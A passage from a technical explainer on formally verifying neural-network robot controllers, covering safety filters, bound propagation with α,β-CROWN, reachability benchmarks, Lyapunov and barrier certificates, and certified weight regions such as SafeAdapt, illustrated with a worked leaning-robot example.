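Simplified models can also leave out inertia. Yang and colleagues designed the barrier for their obstacle-avoidance task as if the controller could set the humanoid's velocity directly, although a real body takes time to slow down. The robot arm from the earlier example moves at 1 metre per second and needs 10 centimetres to stop. If its camera first detects a worker's hand 5 centimetres ahead, the filter with κ = 2 requires the arm to slow immediately to 0.1 metres per second. The arm cannot slow down that quickly, so it hits the hand.

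If the camera never detects the hand, the filter doesn't intervene. In Wu and colleagues' game, the person wore a tracking device, and the filter received that person's position and speed. It would have had no data on a bystander without a tracker. Proving that the filter is correct would not prevent this failure, because the error occurs before the filter starts its calculation.

### When no action is allowed

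A robot may be able to satisfy either of two conditions but not both at once. If one person approaches it from the front and another from behind, one condition may require it to move back and the other to move forward. A quadratic program with both conditions then has no solution. Zhao and colleagues assume this never happens, as do Min and Azizan.

HardNet's formula returns an action even when the assumption is false, and nothing in the output shows that the guarantee has failed. For example, suppose the robot with the weak motor leans at 0.98 degrees and its filter still protects |x| ≤ 1. The lowest push the motor can deliver is −0.1, but the highest push the barrier allows is −0.176. If the network proposes zero, the formula returns −0.176. The motor delivers only −0.1, and the lean rises to 1.076 degrees, above the limit of 1.

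ShardNet can detect this case because all its allowed pieces are empty, but it then has no action to return. Chung and Kousik say ShardNet needs a backup controller, and Wu and colleagues' filter already has one.

The right backup controller depends on the robot and the situation. A robot arm can often just stop, but a humanoid that freezes mid-step may fall on somebody. Stopping can be wrong for an arm too. If its gripper has trapped a worker's forearm against the bench, the backup controller must move the gripper away.

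## Proving that one trained network is safe

A designer can also let the algorithm search freely and then check the network it returns before the robot moves. A program called a verifier checks a whole region of states at once by calculating limits that the network's output cannot exceed anywhere in the region. If every value within those limits is acceptable, so is every output. Trial runs cannot prove this, because even a small region contains infinitely many starting points.

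Suppose the leaning robot has a network with two ReLUs:

u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

One unit responds when the robot leans right and the other when it leans left, so the push is always −x. With a = 1.2, the next lean is 0.2·x, and a robot within one degree of upright will be within 0.2 degrees one step later. Nobody can simplify a network of thousands of units by eye, so a verifier needs a mechanical procedure that works for any network.

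### Bound propagation

The simplest method passes intervals through the network, one operation at a time. If x lies between −1 and 1, each ReLU returns a value between 0 and 1, so the push lies between −1 and 1. The body contributes 1.2·x, which lies between −1.2 and 1.2. The next lean is the sum of the two, so it lies between −2.2 and 2.2. These limits are correct, but they are too loose to show even that the robot stays within one degree.

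Intervals are this loose because they do not record how quantities depend on each other. The robot could reach 2.2 degrees only if it leaned one degree to the right while its network pushed as if the robot were leaning one degree to the left.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how the verifier α,β-CROWN keeps track of these dependencies. It encloses each unit between two straight lines instead of two fixed numbers. If the input z of a ReLU is certain to be positive, the output is simply z, and if z is certain to be negative, the output is zero. If z may lie anywhere from a negative number l to a positive number m, the lines are

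α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ m·(z − l)/(m − l)

where the verifier may choose any slope α from 0 to 1.

For both of the robot's ReLUs, l is −1 and m is 1. To limit the next lean from above, the verifier uses the lower line for the ReLU that it subtracts and the upper line for the one that it adds:

next x ≤ 1.2·x − α·x + 0.5·(1 − x) = 0.5 + (0.7 − α)·x

With α = 0, the upper bound is 1.2, which still proves nothing useful. With α = 0.7, the terms in x cancel and the upper bound is 0.5. The same calculation for the lower bound gives −0.5, so the verifier has proved that a robot within one degree of upright will be within half a degree one step later. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically.

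In a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and works back to the input, replacing each layer with its lines. This takes about as long as calculating the gradients for one training step.

### Branch and bound

The verifier can tighten the limits further by splitting the region. If x lies between 0 and 1, the first ReLU always passes its input on and the second always returns zero. The next lean is exactly 1.2·x − x, or 0.2·x, which lies between 0 and 0.2. The other half of the region gives −0.2 to 0, and the two halves together give the true range. The same split helps plain intervals much less. For x between 0 and 1, they still give −1 to 1.2, because the calculation bounds the body's motion and the push separately, even though both depend on the same x.

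Branch and bound repeats this step where needed. The verifier calculates limits for each box of states, sets aside the boxes that pass, and cuts the others in two. It can cut the longest side or the side along which the bounding line changes most. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once, but the number of boxes may outgrow that capacity. Halving every side of a region with 12 state variables produces 4,096 boxes, and no known method avoids such growth in the worst case.

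α,β-CROWN begins with a search for a counterexample, a state in the region that breaks the rule. If it finds none, it calculates limits for the whole region, and it starts splitting only if those are inconclusive. It returns "verified" if every box passes, "falsified" if it finds a counterexample and "unknown" if time runs out first.

### Reachable sets

A robot runs its network repeatedly, so a verifier has to analyze the closed loop of network and robot. In reachability analysis, the verifier computes a region that contains every state the robot could be in after one step, uses that region as the starting region for the next step, and continues to a chosen time. If none of these regions contains a forbidden state, the robot cannot reach one within that time.

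Any looseness in the limits builds up from step to step. For the leaning robot, plain intervals grow by a factor of 2.2 at each step and exceed 2,600 degrees after ten steps. The enclosure from the straight lines halves at each step, and after ten steps it extends about a thousandth of a degree to either side.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 closed-loop problems with neural-network controllers. The table gives results for three of the tools on some of these problems.

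| Problem | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | proved in 3 s | proved in 3 s | proved in 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 12 | proved in 33 s | proved in 3,466 s | unknown |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | proved in 412 s | proved in 135 s | not proved |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | proved in 2 s | proved in 22 s | proved in 8 s |
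| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | unknown | proved in 67 s | proved in 825 s |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | proved from a smaller region in 227 s | unknown | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | no result | unknown |

The quadrotor's controller has only 192 hidden units, but CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting region into 1,024 boxes to prove that the controller works. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking the region to a hundredth of its width in each of six directions.

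The cart-pole problem has fewer state variables, but its controller issues 500 commands in ten seconds. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent control steps make the enclosures looser. CORA's proof required shrinking each side of the starting region to 40 per cent of its length, which left less than 3 per cent of the original volume. In the docking problem, the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, and no tool has proved that the controller stays within this limit. Simulated runs look stable, but CORA's enclosure grows uncontrollably.

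The controllers in the comparison have at most 1,000 units, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The tools proved and disproved essentially the same cases as in 2025, though JuliaReach became several times faster on some. None of the problems involves a walking robot such as the G1 humanoid, whose 29 joints have 58 positions and speeds, not counting the motion of its trunk.

### Certificates for unlimited time

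A proof that covers five seconds usually doesn't cover the sixth, but it does if an enclosure falls back inside the starting region. The leaning robot's enclosure does this after one step, because every lean of up to one degree becomes a lean of at most half a degree. The interval from −1 to 1 degrees is therefore an invariant set, and a one-step calculation covers all later steps.

For most robots, no convenient box is invariant, and the designer needs a function that describes a better shape. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else and smaller after every step. The states where V is below some level ρ then form an invariant set, provided that V falls everywhere in it. α,β-CROWN can check only boxes, so Li and colleagues place a box around this set and require every state x in the box to meet at least one of two conditions:

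- V(x) ≥ ρ, which means that x lies outside the set
- V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), and the next state is still in the box

The number κ is the fraction of V that the robot must lose at each step.

The robot with the weak motor shows why the first condition is useful. Its network still outputs a push of −x, but the motor delivers at most 0.1 in either direction. Let V be the size of the lean, and let the box run from −1 to 1 degree. V does not fall everywhere in the box, because a lean of 0.6 degrees grows to 0.62. But every state passes with ρ = 0.4 and κ = 0.05. A lean of 0.4 degrees shrinks to 0.38, which is a loss of exactly 5 per cent, and smaller leans lose a larger share. The robot therefore returns to upright from any lean below 0.4 degrees.

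A barrier certificate proves that the robot stays in a safe set, but not that it settles. It uses the same kind of function h as a safety filter. Because no filter corrects the network's actions, the verifier must show that they meet the barrier condition in every safe state.

The function V or h can itself be a neural network. The verifier then treats the certificate, the controller and the equations of motion as one large network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results on two sets of such problems. The first contains safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all 12 cases, proving six certificates correct and finding counterexamples to the other six. The second concerns the stability of a simulated quadrotor with six state variables that moves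 in a vertical plane. Two tools settled all 80 cases, and the other tools proved none.

### Training with a verifier

Designers rarely know a suitable V in advance, so they usually train one. In counterexample-guided training, a learner produces a candidate certificate, often together with a new controller, and a verifier searches for a state where the certificate fails. The learner adds any such state to its training data and retrains.

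Suppose a learner proposes ρ = 0.8 for the robot with the weak motor. The verifier returns a counterexample, a lean of 0.7 degrees that grows to 0.74. The learner then tries ρ = 0.6, and the verifier returns a lean of 0.55 degrees that grows to 0.56. At ρ = 0.4, the verifier finds no counterexample and completes the proof. In practice the learner adjusts thousands of weights instead of one number, and fixing a failure at one state can cause a failure at another.

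Counterexample-guided training does not always end in a proof. Li and colleagues report that it typically needs specially designed starting weights, and that the resulting network may be hard to verify even if it is correct. They favour certified training, which includes the limits the verifier can prove in the training score. For each box of states, the algorithm measures how far the proved limit falls short of the requirement and adjusts the weights to close the gap. The limits come from ordinary matrix operations, so the algorithm can calculate how each weight affects them. During training, it also splits boxes that still fail. For the quadrotor in a vertical plane, certified training produced a model five times faster to verify than one from counterexample-guided training.

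The obstacle problem in the table shows a similar effect. The robust controller learned from whole sets of states instead of single points, and CORA proved it safe about 180 times faster than the ordinary controller. Changing how a controller is trained can therefore speed up a proof as much as using a better verifier.

### How large a network a verifier can handle

Verifiers can handle much larger networks when they only have to check one pass from input to output. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

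Verification has become much faster since *Reluplex* analysed a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLUs and five inputs. The original calculations took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems on these networks with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, but only 123 of 200 for two small vision transformers with at most 76,000 weights each. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than a plain ReLU network, and some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change.

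Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this is weak evidence because the benchmark's designers had removed the cases where they found a counterexample. A tool that always answered "safe" might also have scored 100 per cent. On other benchmarks, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

Even the winner gave one such answer, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Rounding also causes errors, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the robot's computer rounds every result. A state near the limit may therefore pass in one program and fail in another. One long-term goal of Ladner and colleagues is to require each tool to produce a proof of its "safe" answers, which would help with faulty verifiers.

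### Controllers that use a camera

The leaning robot's network receives one number, and the designer can easily specify its possible values. A camera controller receives thousands of pixel values, and almost all combinations of them are noise that no camera would record, so the verifier needs a description of the images that the robot could see.

A proof can start from a recorded image and let every pixel vary slightly. This covers small disturbances but not a worker stepping into view. The MetaRoom benchmark in the 2026 competition is closer to robotics because it tests whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves. Its designers used a detailed three-dimensional map of the room to calculate how much each pixel could change. The best tools settled 99 of 100 cases, but the camera moved only by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction. At that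 scale, covering one metre of travel along a single line would take 50,000 proofs.

Another option is to replace the camera with a generative network that produces an image from a few numbers. Engineers have done this for a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The generator receives the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The generator and controller together form a network with only four inputs and 203,000 weights, and nine tools settled all 60 problems about it. Each problem was to determine whether the controller stays close to a set of simpler linear rules, which engineers can then use to analyse the aircraft's motion. The results hold only for images that the generator can produce, so they do not cover a person on the taxiway if the generator never learned to produce such an image.

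Vision-language-action models, which turn images and written instructions into robot commands, are much larger. OpenVLA, an open model released in 2024, has about 7 billion weights, roughly 90,000 times as many as the larger of the two transformers that α,β-CROWN could only partly verify. Even a much faster verifier would need a precise description of every image and instruction the robot might receive. For such a model, proving that a small safety filter limits its commands correctly is more realistic.

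### When the proof fails

A check can return "unknown" even when the controller is safe. JuliaReach could not prove that the quadrotor reaches its height, but CORA proved it for the same controller and starting region. Plain intervals could not show that the leaning robot stays within one degree, although it never leaves that range. The designer can try a tighter method, a smaller region or more time, but until one of these works, the controller's safety remains unproven.

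A "falsified" result is stronger, but its meaning depends on what the verifier checked. If it checked the robot's motion, the counterexample is a run in which the modelled robot breaks the rule. Three tools each found such a run for a simulated aeroplane in two to seven seconds. CORA also recalculates a simulation that breaks the rule, using guaranteed limits, because rounding errors can make an ordinary simulation misleading.

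When a verifier that checks a certificate rejects a controller, the fault may lie in the certificate instead. Suppose a network pushes the leaning robot by −2·x, where x is the lean in degrees, and a lean of 1 degree to the right becomes 0.8 degrees to the left. The lean shrinks toward zero over time. But if the certificate is a function V that gives leans to the left double weight, V rises from 1 to 1.6 on that step, so the verifier rejects the controller. The same controller passes if V weights both sides equally, because V then falls from 1 to 0.8.

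### What the proof assumes

Every proof is about a model of the robot, and small details of the model can change the result. In one example from Sasaki and colleagues, a pendulum's controller updates its command every twentieth of a second. Three tools proved that the pendulum reaches its permitted range in time and stays there for the required period. A fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as responding continuously, and with the same weights it found a run in which the pendulum arrives too late.

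The stability problems also replace the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them, so the proofs apply to that network. The real quadrotor could behave differently where the network is inaccurate.

A designer can make a proof cover some uncertainty by treating unknown quantities as extra inputs. For the network that pushes by −x, the verifier can let a vary from 0.9 to 1.5 while x varies from −1 to 1. The next lean then stays within 0.5 degrees. The sensor's error can also be an input. If the measured lean may be wrong by up to 0.1 degrees and a is exactly 1.2, the next lean stays within 0.3 degrees. But a proof that assumes small errors does not apply if the sensor sticks at zero, which makes the network stop pushing and the robot fall.

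Lyapunov functions can also account for knocks. This network cuts the lean by 80 per cent at each step. If each knock adds at most ν degrees, a robot that starts within ν/0.8 degrees of upright never leans further than that. For example, if knocks add at most 0.4 degrees, a robot that starts within half a degree of upright stays within half a degree.

People are harder to include in a proof because it must state what they might do. One problem in the comparison concerns a collision-avoidance system whose networks tell a pilot to climb or descend. The pilot may choose from several accelerations that comply with the instruction. When the aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA proves that it avoids the other aircraft if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but finds a near collision if the pilot always chooses the worst one. A proof for a robot arm would likewise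 have to state how fast a worker's hand can move and where it might appear.

The proof also applies only to the weights that the verifier checked. If the leaning robot keeps learning and its push changes from −x to −2.3·x, each step swings it to the opposite side with a lean 10 per cent larger than before. The designer therefore has to run the verifier again whenever the weights change.

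## Certifying a region of weights around a safe network

If a verifier proves a whole region of weights safe, the designer does not have to run it again after every update, because the proof covers any weights the learning algorithm chooses from that region. A certified region is a feasible set containing only safe networks, which Thomas and colleagues doubted users could supply. The designer can find one without describing all the safe networks, by starting from a single safe network and working out how far each of its weights can move.

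### The largest safe box around one network

Suppose the leaning robot starts with w1 = w2 = 1, and "safe" means that its lean shrinks at every step. If a is exactly 1.2, the product w1·w2 must lie between 0.2 and 2.2. Let each weight move by up to r in either direction, which gives a square box centred on (1, 1). The products in this box range from (1 − r)² to (1 + r)², so every pair is safe if

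(1 − r)² > 0.2 and (1 + r)² < 2.2

The upper limit is stricter here, so r can be at most 0.48. If a can be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.5, the limits become 0.5 and 1.9. The lower limit is then stricter, so r can be at most 0.29.

The learning algorithm keeps the weights in the box by clipping them. After each update, it moves any weight outside its range to the nearest end of that range, so (1.4, 1.1) becomes (1.29, 1.1). Clipping takes only two comparisons per weight, so it is practical even for a network with millions of weights.

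The box with r = 0.29 leaves out (1.4, 1.2), although its product of 1.68 is safe for every a in the range. The largest product in the box is 1.66, so the algorithm cannot reach the same policy with other weights in the box. The box also leaves out the whole region where both weights are negative, but that region only gives the same policies as the region where both are positive.

Boxes become narrower in deeper networks. With ten weights of 1 in sequence instead of two, their product ranges from (1 − r)¹⁰ to (1 + r)¹⁰, and r can be at most 0.066.

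### One invariant set for every network in the box

*Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) certifies boxes of this kind for controllers that are Bayesian neural networks, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. The controller draws a new set of weights at every step. The distributions are usually normal and so have no upper or lower limit, which means there is typically a small chance of drawing weights that produce a dangerous command. Lechner and colleagues look for a box around the average weights in which every draw is safe, and the controller then discards any draw outside it.

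The proof uses a single invariant set for the whole box, so the robot stays inside the set even if the controller uses different weights from the box at each step. A learning algorithm could therefore change the weights in the middle of a run, as long as they stayed in the box. A separate proof for each network would give a weaker guarantee, because switching between two stable controllers can make a robot unstable.

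The set contains the states where a second neural network, g, outputs zero or more. Lechner and colleagues train g with the same learner-verifier loop that designers use for other certificates. The verifier searches for a permitted starting state outside the set, a forbidden state inside it, or a state in the set from which some weights in the box would take the robot out of it. The loop retrains only g, not the controller's distributions.

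To check whether any weights lead out of the set, the verifier has to treat the weights as unknowns. Suppose a ReLU in the controller passes on the value z, and the next weight lies between m − ε and m + ε. Because z is never negative, the weight's contribution lies between

(m − ε)·z and (m + ε)·z

Both limits are linear in z, so the verifier can use them in place of the unknown weight. The controller's inputs may be negative, so the first layer needs a few extra variables. Lechner and colleagues proved that if the resulting constraints have a solution, some weights in the box produce the forbidden output.

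They begin with a small ε and enlarge the box until a search fails or time runs out. The table gives the largest boxes they proved safe, measured in standard deviations (σ) of the weights. Every controller had one hidden layer of 16 units. For the last column, they also trained g on random states, labelled by simulating whether the system later reached a forbidden state.

| System | State variables | Random weights | No retraining on counterexamples | With retraining | With retraining and simulated runs |
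|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable linear system | 2 | after the first layer | none | 1.5σ in 569 s | 2σ in 760 s |
| Unstable linear system | 2 | all | 0.2σ in 3 s | 0.5σ in 6 s | 0.5σ in 96 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | after the first layer | none | 2σ in 220 s | 2σ in 40 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | all | none | 0.2σ in 1,729 s | 1.5σ in 877 s |
| Collision avoidance | 3 | after the first layer | none | none | 2σ in 154 s |
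| Collision avoidance | 3 | all | none | none | 1.5σ in 225 s |

Without retraining on counterexamples, the search failed in five of the six cases. For collision avoidance, retraining also failed until the simulated runs provided a better starting point for g. A failed search does not show that a box contains a dangerous network, and Lechner and colleagues leave how to prove this for future work.

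The pendulum's controller has 65 adjustable numbers. If they vary independently and normally, the chance that all 65 fall within 1.5σ of their averages, and so inside the certified box, is about one in 11,000. Nearly every unrestricted draw would therefore land outside the box, although many of those draws may be safe.

### Locally invariant domains

Certified boxes work for ordinary networks too. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) define a locally invariant domain as a connected region of weights that contains the current network and in which every network meets a stated requirement. A region containing only the current network fits this definition but doesn't allow the weights to change, so they look for the largest region they can certify. Because finding the largest region of any shape is intractable, they search only simple shapes such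 as boxes.

The certification uses interval bound propagation, with intervals on the weights and each input held fixed. This calculation gives limits on the network's output and takes about four times as long as an ordinary pass through the network. If the worst output within those limits meets the requirement, so does every network whose weights lie within the intervals.

This speed makes the limits looser. For the leaning robot, the smallest product in the box is exactly (1 − r)², or 1 − 2r + r². Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues multiply two intervals with a formula that uses only their centres and half-widths. For the two weights, it gives a lower limit of

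1 − 2r − r²

This limit is correct but too low by 2r². It stays above 0.5 only if r is at most 0.22, so the program would certify a box with less than 60 per cent of the area of the true one.

The bounds get looser with each layer. A change in an early layer passes through all the later ones, so changes to early weights loosen the bounds on the network's output the most. The largest certified box therefore tends to be narrow in the early layers and wider in the last ones. In a deep network, the early weights may have almost no room to change.

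To find a large box, the program widens it by gradient steps and subtracts a penalty if the proved limits break the requirement. It raises the penalty's multiplier while the requirement fails and lowers it once the requirement holds, so nobody has to choose the right multiplier, unlike in the hiring example. The guarantee does not depend on the multiplier, because the program recalculates the limits for the finished box and bases the certificate on that check.

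### Why the largest box may not be the best

The boxes so far were centred on (1, 1), but they only have to contain it. With a between 0.9 and 1.5, these two boxes both have an area of 0.45 and contain only safe pairs:

- w1 and w2 both from 0.708 to 1.378
- w1 from 0.770 to 1.500, and w2 from 0.650 to 1.266

Only the box with unequal ranges contains (1.4, 1.2). A program that ranks boxes by area does not rank this box higher for containing that policy, even if the robot needs it for its next task.

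Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues had a similar problem with a network that learned to recognise handwritten digits, two at a time. The certified box was still growing after 1,000 rounds of the search, but the boxes that left the most room for learning the next two digits came from early rounds. They suggest that the box later grew mainly in weights with little influence on the output. Their program therefore saves several boxes during the search. In later training, the algorithm can use whichever box is nearest to the proposed weights or gives the best result on the current data.

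Some knowledge of the next task helps much more. One experiment used a small sample of the new digits to find which weights mattered for recognising them. Freezing the other 82.5 per cent allowed the box to be wider for the weights that mattered. Accuracy on the new digits averaged 73 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a box chosen by size alone. Freezing weights without a sample of the new digits gave an average of 39 per cent at best. Results varied widely between runs in all three cases. A robot's designer could try the same method with a few recordings from the robot's next workplace.

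Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their boxes on images and text, not on robots. Computing a box for the small digit network took about 13 seconds. With larger models, they left most of the network fixed and certified boxes only for a small classifier at the end. This avoids the loose bounds of the early layers but prevents those layers from adapting to the new task.

Their requirement concerns an average over all possible inputs, while the program checks only a sample. They allow for this by adding a margin to the measured error:

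√(ln(1/β)/(2N))

N is the number of examples, none of which may have been used in training, and β is the accepted chance that the certificate is wrong. With 1,000 examples and β = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. A robot whose controller chose a dangerous action in 3.9 per cent of situations would soon hurt somebody, so certifying that a controller avoids dangerous actions requires either far more examples or a check of every situation.

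### SafeAdapt, step by step

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) takes a policy that is safe on one task and trains it for another while keeping it safe on the first. It can check every situation because it works with a finite list of states and actions.

One of the test problems, Frozen Lake, is a grid of ice squares with holes in it. An agent has to reach a goal square by moving up, down, left or right, and the run ends if it falls into a hole.

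SafeAdapt first uses a program to mark a move as unsafe if it could put the agent in a hole at the next step. The designer can write a rule such as "moving toward a neighbouring hole is unsafe" instead of listing the unsafe moves by hand. Only squares with at least one unsafe move, which Anisimov and colleagues call safety-critical states, matter for the proof.

SafeAdapt next uses these labels to add up the probabilities that the network gives to the safe moves. This total changes smoothly with the weights, so an algorithm can use it to work out how to adjust them. The finished agent always takes the most probable move, but checking only whether that move is safe gives a yes-or-no answer, which does not show how to adjust the weights.

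If m moves are safe, the total must be greater than

m/(m + 1)

The average probability of a safe move is then greater than 1/(m + 1), so at least one safe move has a probability above this value. The unsafe moves have a combined probability below 1/(m + 1), so none of them can be the most probable. In a square beside one hole, three of the four moves are safe and the threshold is 3/4. SafeAdapt uses the same threshold for all safety-critical states, the highest that any of them requires.

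When the total probability of the safe moves is below the threshold, the agent's choice may be safe or unsafe. Anisimov and colleagues give an example with two safe moves and one unsafe move, where the threshold is 2/3. If the safe moves have probabilities 0.45 and 0.15 and the unsafe one has 0.40, the agent chooses a safe move. If the probabilities become 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the safe total rises from 0.60 to 0.61, but the agent chooses the unsafe move. Training the network to raise the total would therefore not be enough by itself.

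Once the threshold is set, SafeAdapt uses the method of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues to look for the largest box centred on the starting weights. Bound propagation must show that every network in the box keeps the total above the threshold in every safety-critical state.

In the last step, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the new task, and SafeAdapt clips the weights to the box after each update. Every intermediate network, as well as the final one, would still choose safe moves on the old task.

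The starting network has to pass the threshold before a region around it can be certified. In the experiments, Anisimov and colleagues trained a network on the old task and then trained it further on the labelled safe moves. If the network still fails in any safety-critical state, SafeAdapt stops without returning a new policy.

### What SafeAdapt preserved

Anisimov and colleagues moved the holes in a 4-by-4 Frozen Lake and retrained the agent for the new layout. They compared SafeAdapt with ordinary retraining and with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task. The table gives averages over ten training runs. An agent scores 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise.

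| Training for the new layout | Share of safe runs, old layout | Score, old layout | Score, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary retraining | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

All three retrained agents mastered the new layout, so SafeAdapt's restriction did not reduce its performance there. Elastic weight consolidation only partly preserved the old behaviour, because a large enough reward on the new task can outweigh the method's penalty.

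In a second game, the agent had to collect safe apples and avoid poisoned ones. After retraining with any of the methods, it never picked up a poisoned apple in test runs on the old layout. But without SafeAdapt's certificate, it would have chosen an unsafe move in about 7 per cent of the safety-critical states. The agent happened not to reach those states in the test runs, but it might have if it had started from a different square.

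SafeAdapt did not preserve the agent's skill at this game. The agent's score on the old layout fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same drop as with ordinary retraining. The labels cover only the bad apples, so an agent can avoid all of those and still get worse at finding the good ones.

On an 8-by-8 Frozen Lake, the SafeAdapt agent remained perfectly safe on the old layout but reached the new goal in only 88 per cent of runs, while the other methods always reached it. The theorem behind SafeAdapt does not guarantee that the box contains a policy that can complete the new task.

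### What SafeAdapt does not protect

SafeAdapt's certificate covers only the old task. If the holes move, the method does not prevent the agent from falling into them at their new locations while it learns. Likewise, a certificate for a robot arm at one workbench would not cover another bench where people stand in different places.

A designer who can label the dangerous actions at both benches could certify a box of weights for each bench and keep the network's weights in the overlap. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do this for a series of tasks. The overlap of two boxes is also a box, so clipping can still keep the weights inside it, but each added task can shrink the overlap and cannot enlarge it.

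The certificate also assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action, but reinforcement learning algorithms usually try other actions at random during training. With a threshold of 3/4, a certified network may still give unsafe moves almost a quarter of the probability. An agent that kept exploring on the old layout could therefore fall into a hole even if its weights stayed in the box.

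Another assumption is that every safety-critical state has at least one safe action. This is reasonable on a grid, where the agent can turn away from a hole at the last moment. But a moving gripper has no safe action once it is too close to a worker to stop in time. The designer would have to label those states as unsafe too, which requires some knowledge of how the arm moves.

A larger obstacle is that a robot arm's angles and speeds vary continuously, while SafeAdapt needs a finite list of states. The designer could divide the states into small cells and require the network to act safely throughout each one. The designer would then need a model again, because the same action can have different results in different parts of a cell.

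### Projecting the last layer onto approved controllers

Sun and Shoukry (2021) divide the states into cells this way in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*. Their method requires a model of the robot but not a safe starting network. It works out which controllers are safe in each cell, then adjusts the network's weights to match one of them, rather than measuring how far known weights can move.

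Each affine piece of a ReLU network has its own constant and input coefficients. Sun and Shoukry divide the possible constants and coefficients into groups, each of which defines a set of affine controllers. For each cell of states and each group of controllers, a program computes a set that contains every state the robot could reach in one step.

The program then works backwards from the obstacles. If every group of controllers might take the robot from a cell into an obstacle, the program marks that cell as unsafe and treats it as an obstacle too. It repeats this until it finds no more unsafe cells. From each remaining cell, at least one group of controllers keeps the robot within the remaining cells, so these cells form an invariant set.

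Suppose the leaning robot must stay within one degree of upright, and a is exactly 1.2. If its current lean is in the cell from 0.5 to 1 degree, a product w1·w2 between 0.2 and 0.7 gives a next lean between 0.25 and 1 degree. The program approves this group of weights if the cells in that range are also safe. A product between 0 and 0.2 could take the lean to 1.2 degrees, so the program rejects that group.

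During training, a projection changes the last layer so that the network's affine pieces in the cell belong to the approved group. If training produces w1 = 2 and w2 = 0.05, their product is only 0.1. The projection keeps w1 and raises w2 to 0.1, which brings the product to 0.2.

Fixing w1 makes the problem much simpler. The safe pairs form two curved regions, but for a given nonzero w1, the safe values of w2 form a single interval. The same approach works for larger networks, because the earlier layers determine where the affine pieces lie, and the constant and multiples in each piece depend linearly on the last layer. The projection is therefore a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. It works whether w1 is positive or negative. For w1 = −2, it would set w2 to −0.1. It fails for this robot only if w1 is zero, because no value of w2 can then produce a push.

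Sun and Shoukry tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot whose state consisted of its two-dimensional position and its heading. They divided one workspace into 552 cells and another into 904, with 160 groups of controllers in each case. They trained a small network with four hidden units for each safe cell, and the controller switched between these networks as the robot moved. In the plotted runs, the robot avoided every obstacle and reached its goal, even when it started close to obstacles. Networks trained on the same data in the ordinary way, including one with three hidden layers of 128 units, hit obstacles from some of those starts.

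A controller also drove a small robotic car for several laps of a track, and the car stayed within the safe area. The calculation allowed for a limited error in the model of the car, and the guarantee depends on the actual error staying within that limit. It also depends on the motion-capture system that measured the car's position.

The projection guarantees only that the robot avoids obstacles. A network that keeps the robot circling forever in safe cells would satisfy this guarantee, so reaching the goal requires further training and a separate check. When a check fails, the designer can retrain the network for one cell without changing the others.

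The number of cells limits the method to robots with few state variables. In a test on simple linear systems, the method needed 69 cells for two state variables and 17,664 for ten, where building the map of possible moves took almost three hours. The number of cells quadrupled with every two variables added. At that rate, the 58 joint positions and speeds of a G1 humanoid would require about 5 × 10^18 cells.

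### When a good policy lies outside the region

A certified region may leave out the policy the designer would most like to use. If the leaning robot's score rewards weak pushes, and a can range from 0.9 to 1.5, the best safe product is just above 0.5. The exact box around (1, 1) includes products very close to that. But the lowest product in the smaller box that the interval formula certifies is 0.61, so the robot has to push harder than necessary.

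Using several boxes can recover lost policies. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, combine many separate boxes of weights, though for a learned model of the robot's motion rather than its controller. Adding up the probabilities of the boxes gives a lower limit on the chance that the robot reaches its goal safely within a fixed time. For a controller, separate boxes could follow the curved shape of the safe set more closely than one box can, but the learning algorithm would have to choose a box after each update.

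The designer can also move the box as the network learns. Lechner and colleagues sketch an algorithm that certifies a box around the current weights, collects experience using only weights from that box, takes a learning step and clips the result to the box. It then certifies a new box around the new weights. Suppose the algorithm moves the leaning robot's weights from (1, 1) to (1.2, 1.1), which is inside the original box. A new box around this pair can have a half-width of 0.22, so it includes (1.4, 1.2), which was outside the original box.

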